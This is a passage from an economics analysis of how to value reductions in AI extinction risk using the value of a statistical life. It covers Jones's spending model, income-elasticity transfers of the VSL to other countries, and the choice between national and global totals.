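The left side is the utility of one more dollar of consumption. On the right, δ(x) is the extinction risk that remains after spending x, so −δ′(x) is how much one more dollar lowers that risk. V is the utility of life after the period, and β discounts it at about 1 percent a year. Lashkari restates this first-order condition as a rule in dollars. If a life is valued at $10 million, each person should keep paying as long as one more dollar lowers the risk by at least 1 in 10 million.

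Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones has to make assumptions about it. His baseline extinction risk is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of that. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Each further dollar removes less than the one before. His utility function has the same curvature as the one used above.

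Jones first estimates by hand how much to spend on reducing the risk. He lowers the value of life from 180 to about 120 years of consumption because the catastrophe is ten years away, then multiplies by the 0.5 percent risk that could be removed to get a willingness to pay of 60 percent of a year's GDP. He subtracts 20 percentage points for the limited effectiveness of spending, which leaves 40 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Solving the model numerically gives 15.8 percent.

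It would be easy to read the drop from 40 to 15.8 as the correction for using a VSL on a large risk, but only part of it is. The hand estimate treats every dollar given up as equally painful, which is the error that the formula above corrects. It also lets the returns to safety spending fall more slowly than they do in the full model, which has nothing to do with income or the VSL. Correcting either error alone gives 21 or 22 percent, and correcting both gives 15.8. (A third shortcut, in how Jones converts the effectiveness of spending, works the other way. Without it the hand estimate would have been about 47 percent.)

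| Change to one baseline assumption | Share of GDP to spend each year, as published by Jones |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Value of life of $15 million | 20.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
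| Catastrophe after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Catastrophe after 20 years | 10.2% |

Halving the value of life has the same effect as halving the risk, because the solution depends only on their product. More effective spending lowers the best share from 15.8 to 12.5 percent, because less money then achieves most of the risk reduction.

Jones also runs a Monte Carlo simulation, solving the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values. The extinction risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share of that risk from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend averages 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It is zero in 33.1 percent of the runs, mostly because the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. All these results leave out future generations, whom Jones adds in a separate variant.

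These percentages appear too high for a reason unrelated to the VSL. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but measures spending as a share of a ten-year period, and his solution treats the two units as the same. In dollars, the spending costs more than the risk reduction is worth. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth $33,000. The result also conflicts with Jones's own starting point, which valued removing the whole 1 percent risk at 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

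Putting both quantities in ten-year units divides the value of life by ten. The equation uses this value only when multiplied by the risk, so each of Jones's published answers now applies to a risk ten times as large. The 15.8 percent figure is now the best spending for a 10 percent extinction risk, and the 8.3 percent figure is the best for a 5 percent risk, the median response in one survey of AI researchers. For a 1 percent risk, the best spending is zero, as Jones found for a 0.1 percent risk. The simulation solves the same equation, so its mean of 8.1 percent is also too high.

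Jones used the same baseline in slides from August 2025. In the abstract of the published version, chapter 16 of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios.

On the last slide, Jones makes a smaller claim that holds up better, which is that spending about $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of GDP, is straightforward to justify. Over ten years that would be $1 trillion, or about $2,900 per American. At $10 million per life, it would be worth the money if it lowered the extinction risk by 0.03 percentage points. At DOT's $14.2 million, 0.02 points would be enough. Choosing a VSL can't settle whether $1 trillion could lower the risk that much, which is a question about AI safety.

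### Covid-19 and a much larger estimate

Jones took the idea for his model from Covid-19. In 2020, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would pay 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic's deaths, assuming the virus would kill 0.44 percent of people. For the same risk, the one-year formula with lives worth 180 years of consumption gives 44 percent, and multiplying 0.44 percent by 180 gives 79 percent. The 2020 figure is probably lower because Covid mainly killed older people, whose remaining years would be worth less than 180 years of consumption. It is still the most useful comparison for an AI catastrophe, because it concerns a real event and a risk well above ordinary job risks.

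Actual behaviour is harder to interpret. Jones calculates that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. But the 0.3 percent covers people who died despite the response. A value of life would have to be calculated from the deaths the response prevented, and that number is much less certain. Jones also says there is little sense that the 4 percent was optimal.

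Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far higher figures. They ask what fixed share of consumption a planner acting for all of humanity would give up every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction from AI while keeping the same very fast growth. The planner would give up about 70 percent or more. With growth of 30 percent a year and a discount rate of 3 percent, the share is 87.5 percent. Even with a 1 percent immediate risk and another 1 percent risk fifty years later, the share is at least 10 percent.

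These results can't usefully be compared with Jones's, though they are four or five times as large, because they concern a different question. At 30 percent growth, consumption would grow eightfold in about seven years, so people who then gave up 87.5 percent of it would still consume as much as they do today. They would be paying mostly out of wealth that AI had created, whereas a government deciding what to spend in 2026 has to raise the money from present incomes.

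Growiec and Prettner also do not use an agency's VSL, and instead derive the value of life from their utility function. Their printed results imply a value close to 700 years of current consumption in the 87.5 percent case, compared with Jones's 180. The function is logarithmic, and under it the planner is far better off today than at the consumption level where life has no value. They chose it as the cautious option because a planner with a more curved function would give up almost everything. They also warn that nobody knows whether people's attitudes to saving and spending are much of a guide to how humanity should treat extinction.

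Their figures, like the formula, rise less than proportionally with the risk. In the 87.5 percent case, simple multiplication implies that the planner would give up 208 percent of consumption every year. At a tenth of the risk, multiplication gives 21 percent, while the exact answer is about 19 percent.

### When the risk of death is already high

So far only the reduction in risk has mattered, not the risk people start from. That holds when they pay before the danger arrives, with money they would otherwise have spent in safety. The starting risk does matter when they pay with money they were saving for later, because they would enjoy that money only if they survived. The more likely they are to die, the less they lose by giving it up, which economists call the dead-anyway effect.

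Lashkari's wage equation gives the size of the effect. At a baseline risk π, the slope becomes u ÷ ((1 − π) × u′), so willingness to pay for a small reduction in risk rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − π). A baseline risk of 1 percent raises it by 1 percent, and a baseline risk of 10 percent raises it by 11 percent. At 50 percent, which Growiec and Prettner give as Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the risk from AI, willingness to pay doubles. Heirs normally weaken the effect because they can still use the money after someone dies, but an extinction would leave no heirs, so the effect would apply in full.

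For most estimates of AI risk, an analyst can leave this adjustment out, because it is small compared with DOT's range of $8.1 million to $20.1 million and does not apply to money that people would otherwise have spent before the catastrophe. An analyst who believes that extinction is as likely as not should state the adjustment separately, because it comes from money being worth less to people who expect to die, not from their lives being worth more.

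### When simple multiplication is safe

The VSL multiplied by the reduction in each person's risk gives the payment it implies. The test is to divide that payment by the person's consumption over the years in which they would pay. With the utility function used here, the implied payment overstates willingness to pay by exactly the resulting percentage. With logarithmic utility, the error is about half as large.

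If the result is below 10 percent, multiplication is safe, because the error is much smaller than the uncertainty in the VSL. If the result is above 10 percent, the analyst should divide the total by 1 plus the result, written as a decimal. If it is near or above 100 percent, the corrected figure still depends heavily on the choice of utility function, and the analyst should show figures for more than one.

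The running example passes this check. Its benefit of $1,420 per American per year is about 2.5 percent of the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023, so the correction lowers the US total only from $4.8 trillion to $4.7 trillion. If people had to pay for all ten years in one year, the benefit would be 25 percent of annual consumption and the corrected total would be about $3.9 trillion.

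The test uses the reduction in risk, which can be small even when the catastrophe is likely. Lowering the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 9.9 percent reduces each person's risk by 0.1 percentage points, the same as in the running example. Spread over a decade, that reduction is close to the yearly risks in the wage studies, so the analyst is not extrapolating with respect to the size of the risk. An action that removed the whole 10 percent would fail the test, since its result would be about 250 percent.

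The same applies to many small actions combined. Fifty programmes that each lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points would each pass the test alone, but together they would lower it by 5 points, and the result would be about 127 percent. An analyst comparing a whole AI safety budget with its benefits should therefore run the test once, on the combined reduction.

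## Carrying the value to other countries with an income elasticity

About 96 percent of the expected deaths avoided in the running example would be outside the United States, but DOT's $14.2 million comes from the wages of American workers. Benefit transfer means estimating a VSL for one population by adjusting a figure measured in another. The usual adjustment is for income alone:

country VSL = US VSL × (country income ÷ US income)^elasticity

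Dividing both sides by the country's income shows how the VSL compares with what people there earn:

country VSL ÷ country income = (US VSL ÷ US income) × (country income ÷ US income)^(elasticity − 1)

DOT's figure is about 165 times US output per person, which is roughly $86,000. With an elasticity of 1, the VSL is 165 times income in every country. With an elasticity below 1, the multiple is higher in poorer countries, and with an elasticity above 1 it is lower. (Whether an analysis should give lives unequal values at all is a separate question, which comes up when adding countries together.)

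### Why analysts borrow a US figure

Most countries have no reliable VSL of their own. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, looked for VSL studies from the 172 countries that the World Bank had classed as low- or middle-income at any time in the previous 20 years. They found 26 that met their criteria. These covered only 15 countries, none of which was still low-income by 2019.

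The studies also varied in quality. Only 10 of the 18 surveys tested whether people would pay more for a larger reduction in risk, and only six of those found a significant difference. Many of the wage studies had weak data on deaths at work.

Wage evidence is especially scarce outside rich countries. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) collected 953 estimates from 68 labour market studies, and 763 of the estimates were for the United States. The rest covered 13 countries, of which only India and Pakistan were not high-income.

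A transferred value can also differ from a country's official one. The UK Department for Transport used a VSL of $2.3 million in 2015, while Viscusi and Masterman's transfer from the United States gives $7.4 million. For Australia, the figures are $2.7 million and $10.3 million. The formula adjusts only for income, so differences in how the two governments chose their studies remain in the result. An analyst who transfers the US DOT's figure to Britain implicitly assumes that the DOT's methods are better than the British ones.

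### Choosing incomes and exchange rates

Analysts usually measure income with gross domestic product (GDP) or gross national income (GNI) per person, because the World Bank publishes both for nearly every country. Hammitt (2017), in *Extrapolating the value per statistical life between populations*, shows that other measures can give different results. The United States is about 20 times richer than Vietnam and 70 times richer than Ethiopia by GDP per person, but 30 and 75 times richer by what households buy for themselves. The gap with Vietnam grows more partly because Vietnam's government provides over a third of what households there consume. Using household purchases instead of GDP would lower Vietnam's VSL by a third with an elasticity of 1.0, and by nearly half with an elasticity of 1.5. Hammitt does not think theory can determine which measure is right.

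Analysts also have to choose between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity (PPP), which accounts for a dollar buying more in poor countries. In 2015, India's income per person was $1,600 at market rates and $6,060 at PPP. Malawi's was $340 and $1,120.

With an elasticity of 1.0 and these 2015 incomes, DOT's $14.2 million becomes about $406,000 for India at market rates and $1.49 million at PPP. The two figures differ almost entirely because the PPP figure is in international dollars, each of which buys in India what one US dollar buys in the United States. Converting it to US dollars at market rates gives about $392,000, close to the first figure.

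At elasticities other than 1, the choice between market rates and PPP changes the value. With an elasticity of 1.5, market rates give India a value of about $69,000. PPP gives 481,000 international dollars, or about $127,000 at market rates, which is nearly twice as much. Market rates make India look poorer than it is, and an elasticity above 1 means that understating income lowers the value by an even larger proportion.

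Robinson and colleagues prefer PPP because it better reflects what else people could buy with the money they spend on safety. Viscusi and Masterman used market exchange rates, mainly to match the World Bank's income groups. PPP is the better choice for the transfer, but the result is in international dollars, so an analyst has to convert it before comparing it with a cost in US dollars.

The two incomes in the formula should come from the same year as the VSL. India's PPP income was 6.0 percent of the US level in 2007 and 10.5 percent in 2015, although revised price data may account for some of that rise. With an elasticity of 1.0, using the 2007 incomes would lower India's VSL from $1.49 million to about $850,000. DOT's yearly update doesn't prevent this error, because it covers income growth only in the United States.

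### How much the VSL changes with income

Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, argue that the elasticities US agencies then used (0.4 to 0.6) give nonsensical values at very low incomes. They compared the United States, with a VSL of $6.3 million and an average income of $46,000, with sub-Saharan Africa, where the average income was $1,900. With an elasticity of 0.5, the average person in the region would have a VSL of $1.3 million and would pay $130, or 7 percent of a year's income, to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. The average American would pay 1.4 percent. Someone living on $1,900 needs most of it for food, shelter and basic health care. Many of these purchases also reduce the risk of death, and at a much lower price, so the person would probably run out of money before spending $130 to avoid this risk.

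Elasticities this low come mostly from comparisons within rich countries. Hammitt and Robinson found higher ones in studies that followed a country as it grew richer. The elasticity was 2.0 to 3.0 in Taiwan between 1982 and 1997, when real output per person grew about 2.5-fold, and 1.5 to 1.7 in the United States between 1940 and 1980. Attitudes to risk may also have changed over those years, so income growth may not explain the whole rise in the VSL. In a study of American workers, the elasticity fell from 2.24 among the lowest-paid to 1.23 among the highest-paid. But even the lowest-paid workers in that study earned around $20,000 a year, far more than most people in poor countries.

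Viscusi and Masterman used their 953 wage estimates to estimate separate elasticities for the United States and other countries. They first corrected for publication selection bias, which arises when researchers or journals hold back results that look wrong. Imprecise estimates should fall evenly on both sides of the true value, so if most of the published ones are high, low ones were probably held back. Including each estimate's standard error in the regression can correct for this. After the correction, the elasticity was 0.52 within the United States and 1.10 elsewhere (95 percent confidence interval 0.96 to 1.25).

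They rounded the international elasticity to 1.0 and transferred a US VSL of $9.6 million, in 2015 dollars, to 189 countries. The resulting values range from $45,000 for Burundi to $18.3 million for Bermuda. The table gives their averages for three income groups, with two other elasticities for comparison. High-income countries average $6.4 million at an elasticity of 1.0.

| Country group, with average income per person | Elasticity 0.52 | Elasticity 1.0 | Elasticity 2.0 |
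|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income ($621) | $931,000 | $107,000 | $1,000 |
| Lower-middle-income ($2,441) | $1.90 million | $420,000 | $18,000 |
| Upper-middle-income ($7,146) | $3.31 million | $1.2 million | $157,000 |

The international elasticity is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The regression includes a separate constant for each article, so it estimates the elasticity from income differences between estimates in the same article, not by comparing articles about richer and poorer countries. The foreign estimates also look distorted, because they average $15.6 million, compared with $13.0 million for the United States, although incomes in the foreign samples are about 30 percent lower. Viscusi and Masterman attribute this to researchers abroad treating US results as the benchmark. If they are right, the foreign studies are an unreliable basis for an elasticity, even after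 a statistical correction.

Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimated the elasticity again using 1,145 survey estimates of the VSL from 27 countries. They used quantile regression, which estimates the elasticity separately for low and high VSLs. The elasticity was about 1.0 for the lowest VSLs. For VSLs above $2 million, it was 0.55 with controls for features such as the respondents' age and the size of the risk, and 0.85 without them.

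Masterman and Viscusi recommend 0.85 for transfers between countries, although 0.55 is better known. The model without controls, which gives 0.85, also picks up the combined effect of other things that influence the VSL and tend to differ between rich and poor countries. They would use 0.55 to compare groups within one country. Their method applies 0.85 down to an income of $8,809, about 16 percent of the US level, and 1.0 below that. This raises the averages for the three groups in the table to $140,000, $554,000 and $1.6 million.

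Masterman and Viscusi also answer the objection that poor people could not pay such a large share of their income. They argue that nobody knows the right share, so it is better to estimate it than to decide in advance which shares are acceptable. That would settle the matter if they had estimates for the poorest countries, but none of their 1,145 estimates came from a low-income country, and only 7 percent came from lower-middle-income ones. Any elasticity used for the poorest countries is still a guess about incomes that nobody has studied, so it is worth checking whether the result is plausible.

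For each usable estimate from a low- or middle-income country, Robinson and colleagues calculated the income elasticity that would produce it from the US figure. The elasticities ranged from 1.1 to 2.6, with a mean of 1.5, which they adopted as their default.

Their selection of estimates helps explain why every elasticity is above 1. They started with 27 results and dropped 12 because the VSL was either less than 20 times income or implausibly high compared with income, which for a much poorer country meant a higher multiple of income than in the United States. By the second formula above, a poorer country has a lower multiple than the United States only if the elasticity is above 1, so dropping the high multiples removed the evidence for lower elasticities. Dropping the low multiples removed some evidence for even higher elasticities. The mean of 1.5 therefore reflects their view of what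 is plausible as well as the data.

The OECD's 2025 meta-analysis, the newest large review, pools 277 studies and more than 4,000 estimates, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition. The review's chapter *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* uses an elasticity of 1 by default and recommends also testing 0.5 for high-income countries and 1.5 for low- and middle-income ones.

The OECD prefers that analysts start from its own base values rather than a US agency's. These are $8.5 million for the United States, $8.4 million for the European Union and about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries, in 2022 dollars. DOT's value for that year was $12.5 million, so starting from the OECD's US figure would lower every transferred value by about a third. The European value is almost as high as the American one even though incomes are considerably lower in Europe, so income explains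 only part of the difference between countries.

### What theory adds

Hammitt shows that the elasticity should be higher than people's relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as they get richer. If relative risk aversion is 2, having 1 percent more money makes each further dollar worth about 2 percent less. A person with 1 percent more money then gives up less wellbeing with each dollar they spend on safety, which alone raises their VSL by about 2 percent. Richer people also gain more from surviving, because they have more money to enjoy while alive, and this raises their VSL further. Hammitt cites one source for a reasonable range of relative risk aversion, 0.5 to 2.5, and other work in which typical estimates are 2 or more.

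That leaves elasticities of 0.4 to 0.6 with little support in theory, and it also creates a problem for one of the utility functions used earlier to correct for large risks. Logarithmic utility has a relative risk aversion of exactly 1 and implies an elasticity slightly above 1, which fits the evidence across countries reasonably well. The more curved function, a constant minus 1/c, has a relative risk aversion of 2, so it implies an elasticity above 2. At an elasticity of exactly 2, a country with one-fiftieth of US income would have a VSL of only $5,680, or about three years' income. The more curved function may still describe how Americans would feel about giving up part of their income, but it is a bad guide to how people in very poor countries value their lives.

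Other differences between countries could also affect the VSL. People in poorer countries face higher death rates, but Hammitt calculates that this should hardly change the VSL. The effect of a shorter life expectancy is unclear. People with fewer years ahead gain less from surviving, but they can also spend their savings faster, so they give up less by paying for safety. Family support may matter too, since parents may be less anxious to avoid dying if they know that relatives would look after their children. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to add them to the formula.

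### Working the example from $14.2 million

The table applies three elasticities to countries with one-tenth and one-fiftieth of US income, taking US income as $86,000. The last column gives the share of a year's income that the average person would pay to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, about the yearly risk reduction in the running example.

| Country's income per person | Elasticity | VSL | Multiple of a year's income | Share of income for a 1-in-10,000 reduction |
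|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,600 (one-tenth) | 0.5 | $4.5 million | 522 | 5.2% |
| $8,600 (one-tenth) | 1.0 | $1.42 million | 165 | 1.7% |
| $8,600 (one-tenth) | 1.5 | $449,000 | 52 | 0.5% |
| $1,720 (one-fiftieth) | 0.5 | $2.0 million | 1,168 | 11.7% |
| $1,720 (one-fiftieth) | 1.0 | $284,000 | 165 | 1.7% |
| $1,720 (one-fiftieth) | 1.5 | $40,000 | 23 | 0.2% |

The $2.0 million is the least plausible result. It implies that someone living on $1,720 a year would pay about $200 a year for a decade for the same reduction in risk that an American would buy with 1.7 percent of income. That payment is more than 10 percent of that person's income, the limit for safe multiplication. The $4.5 million for the less poor country is only slightly more plausible, because it implies that people there would pay three times the share of income that Americans would.

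At the other end, $40,000 is about 23 years' income, roughly what the person might expect to earn in the rest of their life, which leaves almost nothing for the value of being alive. The remaining values are between 52 and 165 times income, and none is obviously wrong. Masterman and Viscusi's stepped method gives similar figures: about $1.9 million for the country with one-tenth of US income and $375,000 for the country with one-fiftieth.

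The choice of elasticity therefore matters much more for poor countries than for rich ones. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 divides the VSL by 10 in a country with one-tenth of US income, and by 50 in a country with one-fiftieth. At 80 percent of US income, the same change lowers the VSL by a fifth, from $12.7 million to $10.2 million, which is less than the uncertainty in DOT's figure.

### Floors for very low incomes

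High elasticities can give values that are too low, so some economists set a floor. Hammitt and Robinson use the present value of a person's expected future income or consumption. The VSL exceeds this amount because people who die lose everything they would have bought and also whatever else made life worth living. Formally, the VSL is the utility of being alive divided by the utility of one more dollar, and it is greater than the dollars a person has to spend because the last dollar adds less utility than the average dollar.

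In Hammitt and Robinson's 2007 data, Liberia had an income of $290 per person at PPP. Transferring the VSL to Liberia with an elasticity of 1.5 gives $3,200. An average adult there could expect to live another 41 years and consume about $6,500 over that time, discounted at 3 percent. That consumption is the floor for the VSL, and the transferred value is only half of it.

Robinson and colleagues simplify the floor to 20 times annual income, because an adult of average age should have at least 20 years left to live. With an elasticity of 1.5, the floor applies only in countries where income per person is below about $1,260, or 1/68 of the US level. At one-hundredth of US income, the formula gives $14,200 and the floor raises it to $17,200. Hammitt and Robinson's floor is slightly higher, because discounted future income in the poor countries in their table is about 22 to 24 times annual income.

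The floor is sensible, but it has less support than the derivation suggests. Hammitt points out that the standard model does not guarantee it. If people care nearly as much about leaving money to their heirs as about living to spend it, they lose less by dying, and their VSL can be lower than their wealth. This exception would not apply in an extinction, which leaves no heirs. We also cannot use the studies to test the floor, because Robinson and colleagues had already removed every result below 20 times income.

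The World Health Organization has since adopted a similar approach in an interim protocol, which builds on *Reference Case Guidelines for Benefit-Cost Analysis in Global Health and Development* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2019). In *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, Pega, Momen and colleagues use the protocol to estimate VSLs for 182 of the organisation's 194 member states from GNI per person at PPP. They warn that the estimates rely on extrapolation, and they call for more research in low- and middle-income countries.

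For the running example, an elasticity of 1.0 is the best central choice. The OECD recommends it, the two studies by Viscusi and Masterman support it for poorer countries, and it keeps the VSL at the same multiple of income everywhere. An analyst should also try 1.5 for low- and middle-income countries, with the VSL floor of 20 times income. An elasticity of 0.5 is reasonable only as a test for countries with incomes close to America's.

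### Why average income can give the wrong answer

A single calculation using the world's average income can replace the separate country values if the elasticity is exactly 1 and the average weights each country by its population. The OECD bases its global VSL on average world income in this way. The mean across its studies was $5.5 million, but the studies came from countries richer than the world as a whole, so the OECD scaled the mean down to $2.7 million.

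At any other elasticity, the shortcut gives a different answer from averaging the country values. Suppose one-fifth of people live in a country with US income and four-fifths in a country with one-tenth of that income. Average income is then 28 percent of the US level.

| Elasticity | Average of the two countries' VSLs, by population | VSL from average income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $6.4 million | $7.5 million |
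| 1.0 | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| 1.5 | $3.2 million | $2.1 million |

With an elasticity of 1.5, the VSL rises faster than income, so the rich country contributes a larger share of the average VSL than of average income. The shortcut of using average income therefore gives a value that is a third too low. With an elasticity of 0.5, it gives a value that is 17 percent too high. A floor or a stepped elasticity also makes the shortcut inaccurate, because the same formula no longer applies to every country. In all these cases, the analyst has to calculate a VSL for each country and then take the population-weighted average.

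The same problem exists inside each country, where incomes also vary. Applying an elasticity of 1.5 to a country's mean income gives less than the average of its residents' own VSLs. Correcting this would require each country's full income distribution, and the error is usually small compared with the uncertainty in the elasticity. The VSL can also be set for the typical household instead of the mean income, so the OECD also publishes a VSL for a household with the median income. Median income is generally 10 to 20 percent below mean income in OECD member countries.

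## Adding up across countries: national totals, global totals and equal values

An analyst with a VSL for every country still has to decide whose deaths to count and how to add them up. People have standing in an analysis if it counts their gains and losses. A government that gives standing only to its own people needs only its own VSL. One that gives standing to everyone can add up each country's income-adjusted value, give every life the same value, or apply equity weights, which are multipliers that make a dollar gained or lost count more for a poorer person. Depending on these choices, the total in the running example is between $4.8 trillion and $116 trillion, a far wider range than the one between DOT's low and high values.

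### Counting one country's people

Shulman and Thornley count only Americans in their main calculation, in which a 0.1-point fall in the probability of catastrophe avoids 181,500 expected deaths. At $7 million each, the low end of DOT's range for 2021, that is worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount at 7 percent a year:

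$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion, so it passes. The items they list come to about $320 billion, including about $176 billion for preventing biological catastrophes, $122 billion for a network to look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater, and at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. If the AI part were assessed alone, it would break even by lowering the probability of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. The calculation doesn't show whether $10 billion of AI safety work would achieve that.

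The $646 billion estimate is deliberately low. With DOT's central value for 2021 ($11.8 million), a discount rate of 3 percent and a fall of 0.5 points, the benefit rises to $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points the better estimate. Using it multiplies the benefit by five, while the higher VSL and the lower discount rate together multiply it by about 2.5.

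They start with Americans because they want a catastrophe policy that a democratic government could adopt and keep, and policies based on cost-benefit analysis tend not to make citizens pay much more than is in their own interest. The programme still passes the cost-benefit test if only Americans alive in 2025 are counted. About 80 percent of the American years of life it would save belong to them, and 80 percent of $646 billion is $517 billion.

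National counting works less well for small countries. In a country of 5 million people with American incomes, the action in the running example would avoid 5,000 expected deaths, worth $71 billion. If the action cost $100 billion, that country would reject it, although the United States would value the same action at $4.8 trillion. If all countries were small, each could have a sound national reason to reject every such action.

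Shulman and Thornley argue for also counting foreigners, because saving the lives of people in other countries matters morally too. They add that the Biden administration already counted harm to foreigners in its social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage done by each extra ton of carbon dioxide. They say this changed the balance of costs and benefits for important decisions such as limits on power plant emissions.

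Their other reason appeals to self-interest. An action that protects everyone gives other governments a reason to share its cost. They imagine an action that costs $1 trillion and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans, $646 billion, is too small to justify the United States paying for it alone, but a coalition could still afford it. With an income elasticity of 1.0 and market exchange rates, each country's benefit is proportional to its output, and the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. The benefit to all countries together would then be around $2.4 trillion. If the countries split the cost in proportion to output, the American share would be about $270 billion, well below the benefit to Americans.

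### Standing in US guidance

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, a regulatory analysis under OMB's 2003 circular should focus on domestic effects, meaning those on citizens and residents, rather than global ones. If an agency chooses to estimate effects abroad, it should report them separately. The 340 million people in the running example fit this rule because the Census Bureau counts all residents, whether or not they are citizens.

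OMB briefly changed course in 2023. In April it proposed revising Circular A-4 to reflect newer economic research (Hay and Xie 2023, *Circular A-4*), and it issued the final version in November. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that OMB kept its recommendations to take a global point of view when setting an analysis's geographic scope and to weight benefits and costs by who receives them. Agencies therefore had official support for both a global total and equity weights for a little over a year.

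That ended in January 2025, when President Trump directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the one from 2003, in the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). CPAC, a conservative campaign group, had objected that the 2023 version set global benefits against domestic costs. The complaint has some force when American taxpayers would bear the whole cost of protecting everyone. But a global analysis should also count costs that fall abroad, so the mismatch comes from who pays for a rule, not from an arithmetic mistake. Reporting American and foreign benefits separately, as the 2003 circular specifies, lets readers see both.

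US estimates of the damage from carbon dioxide are the main precedent for global counting. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves 'Social Cost of Carbon' Metric to Side Burner*, the Obama administration counted damage worldwide, not just at home, because a ton emitted anywhere affects the whole world. The reporter Lisa Friedman writes that the estimate was $42 a ton under Obama, less than $5 in Trump's first term and $190 under Biden. The choice between global and domestic counting explains only part of these differences, since the administrations also disagreed about discount rates.

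The current administration has returned to domestic counting and gone further. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025) ended the government's uniform estimate of the money value of greenhouse gas damage. Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to consider only domestic effects unless they had to analyse effects abroad, to "prioritize the interests of the American people." Where courts require agencies to measure emissions, he told them not to put a dollar value on the effects, because the uncertainties are too great. His list of uncertainties includes future economic growth and population in every country, which a purely domestic estimate would largely avoid.

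The memo applies to greenhouse gases, so it sets no rule for AI, but the argument for global counting applies well to AI too. An American action that prevents extinction protects people in every country equally, just as an American cut in emissions affects the climate everywhere. In the running example, an agency following the 2003 circular would report a domestic benefit of $4.8 trillion. It could report the benefit to other countries separately, but it would still have to decide how to value preventing deaths abroad.

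### Adding up what people would pay

The most direct method multiplies each country's own VSL by the expected deaths avoided there and sums the results. Economists who defend it argue that a value should reflect what the people at risk would pay. If the elasticity is 1.0, someone living on $1,720 a year might pay about $28 for a 1-in-10,000 reduction in risk. At the American rate, the same reduction is worth $1,420. A government that taxed this person $1,420 for it would take most of their income and spend it on something they value less than food, housing or school fees. The person would be worse off in their own judgement, even though the official analysis showed a benefit.

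That argument is strong when the people at risk also pay for the protection. If someone else pays, or creates the risk, a low willingness to pay mostly reflects a lack of money. Two people may want equally badly to go on living even though one can offer fifty times as much as the other. Adding up their offers also assumes that a dollar matters equally to both, which is itself a moral choice.

Climate economists had this dispute publicly in 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, was completing its second round of reports. One chapter reviewed estimates of climate damage that used a value of about $1.5 million for a death in a rich country and roughly a tenth of that for a death in a poor one. Campaigners, led by Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute in London, and delegates from developing countries objected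 strongly. People in poor countries had emitted the least and stood to suffer the most, yet each of their deaths would add the least to the damage estimate.

David Pearce's team of economists kept its values of a statistical life in the chapter. But the governments that approved the report's summary inserted a caution that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

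Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce, who had helped write the chapter, replied to their critics two years later. *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages* (1997) separates two steps that the critics had treated as one. An analyst first estimates what people in each country would pay, which depends on their incomes, whether or not those incomes are fair. The analyst then adds up the estimates, and can use equity weights to correct for a distribution of income they consider unfair. The paper derives these weights from an explicit view of how wellbeing depends on income and how much inequality matters. It finds that weighting can raise the estimate of global damage considerably, although some versions lower it. It also finds that giving every life the same value is consistent with many reasonable views of social welfare, but not with all of them.

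They rightly reply that willingness to pay is a fact about people and should not change to suit the analyst's ethics. But they also concede much of the critics' case, because if the sum needs equity weights whenever incomes are unfairly distributed, an unweighted total is complete only for people who accept the present distribution or expect someone to correct it by other means. The damage estimates that caused the protest were mostly unweighted.

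### Giving every life the same value

In the United States, DOT, EPA, HHS and the Department of Homeland Security each already apply a single VSL to rich and poor Americans, although richer people would pay more for the same reduction in risk. Farrow, in *When All Lives Matter Equally*, doubts that any politician or official would value a life in a low-income group below one in a high-income group. He also points out that US policy does not seem to value risks to foreigners equally.

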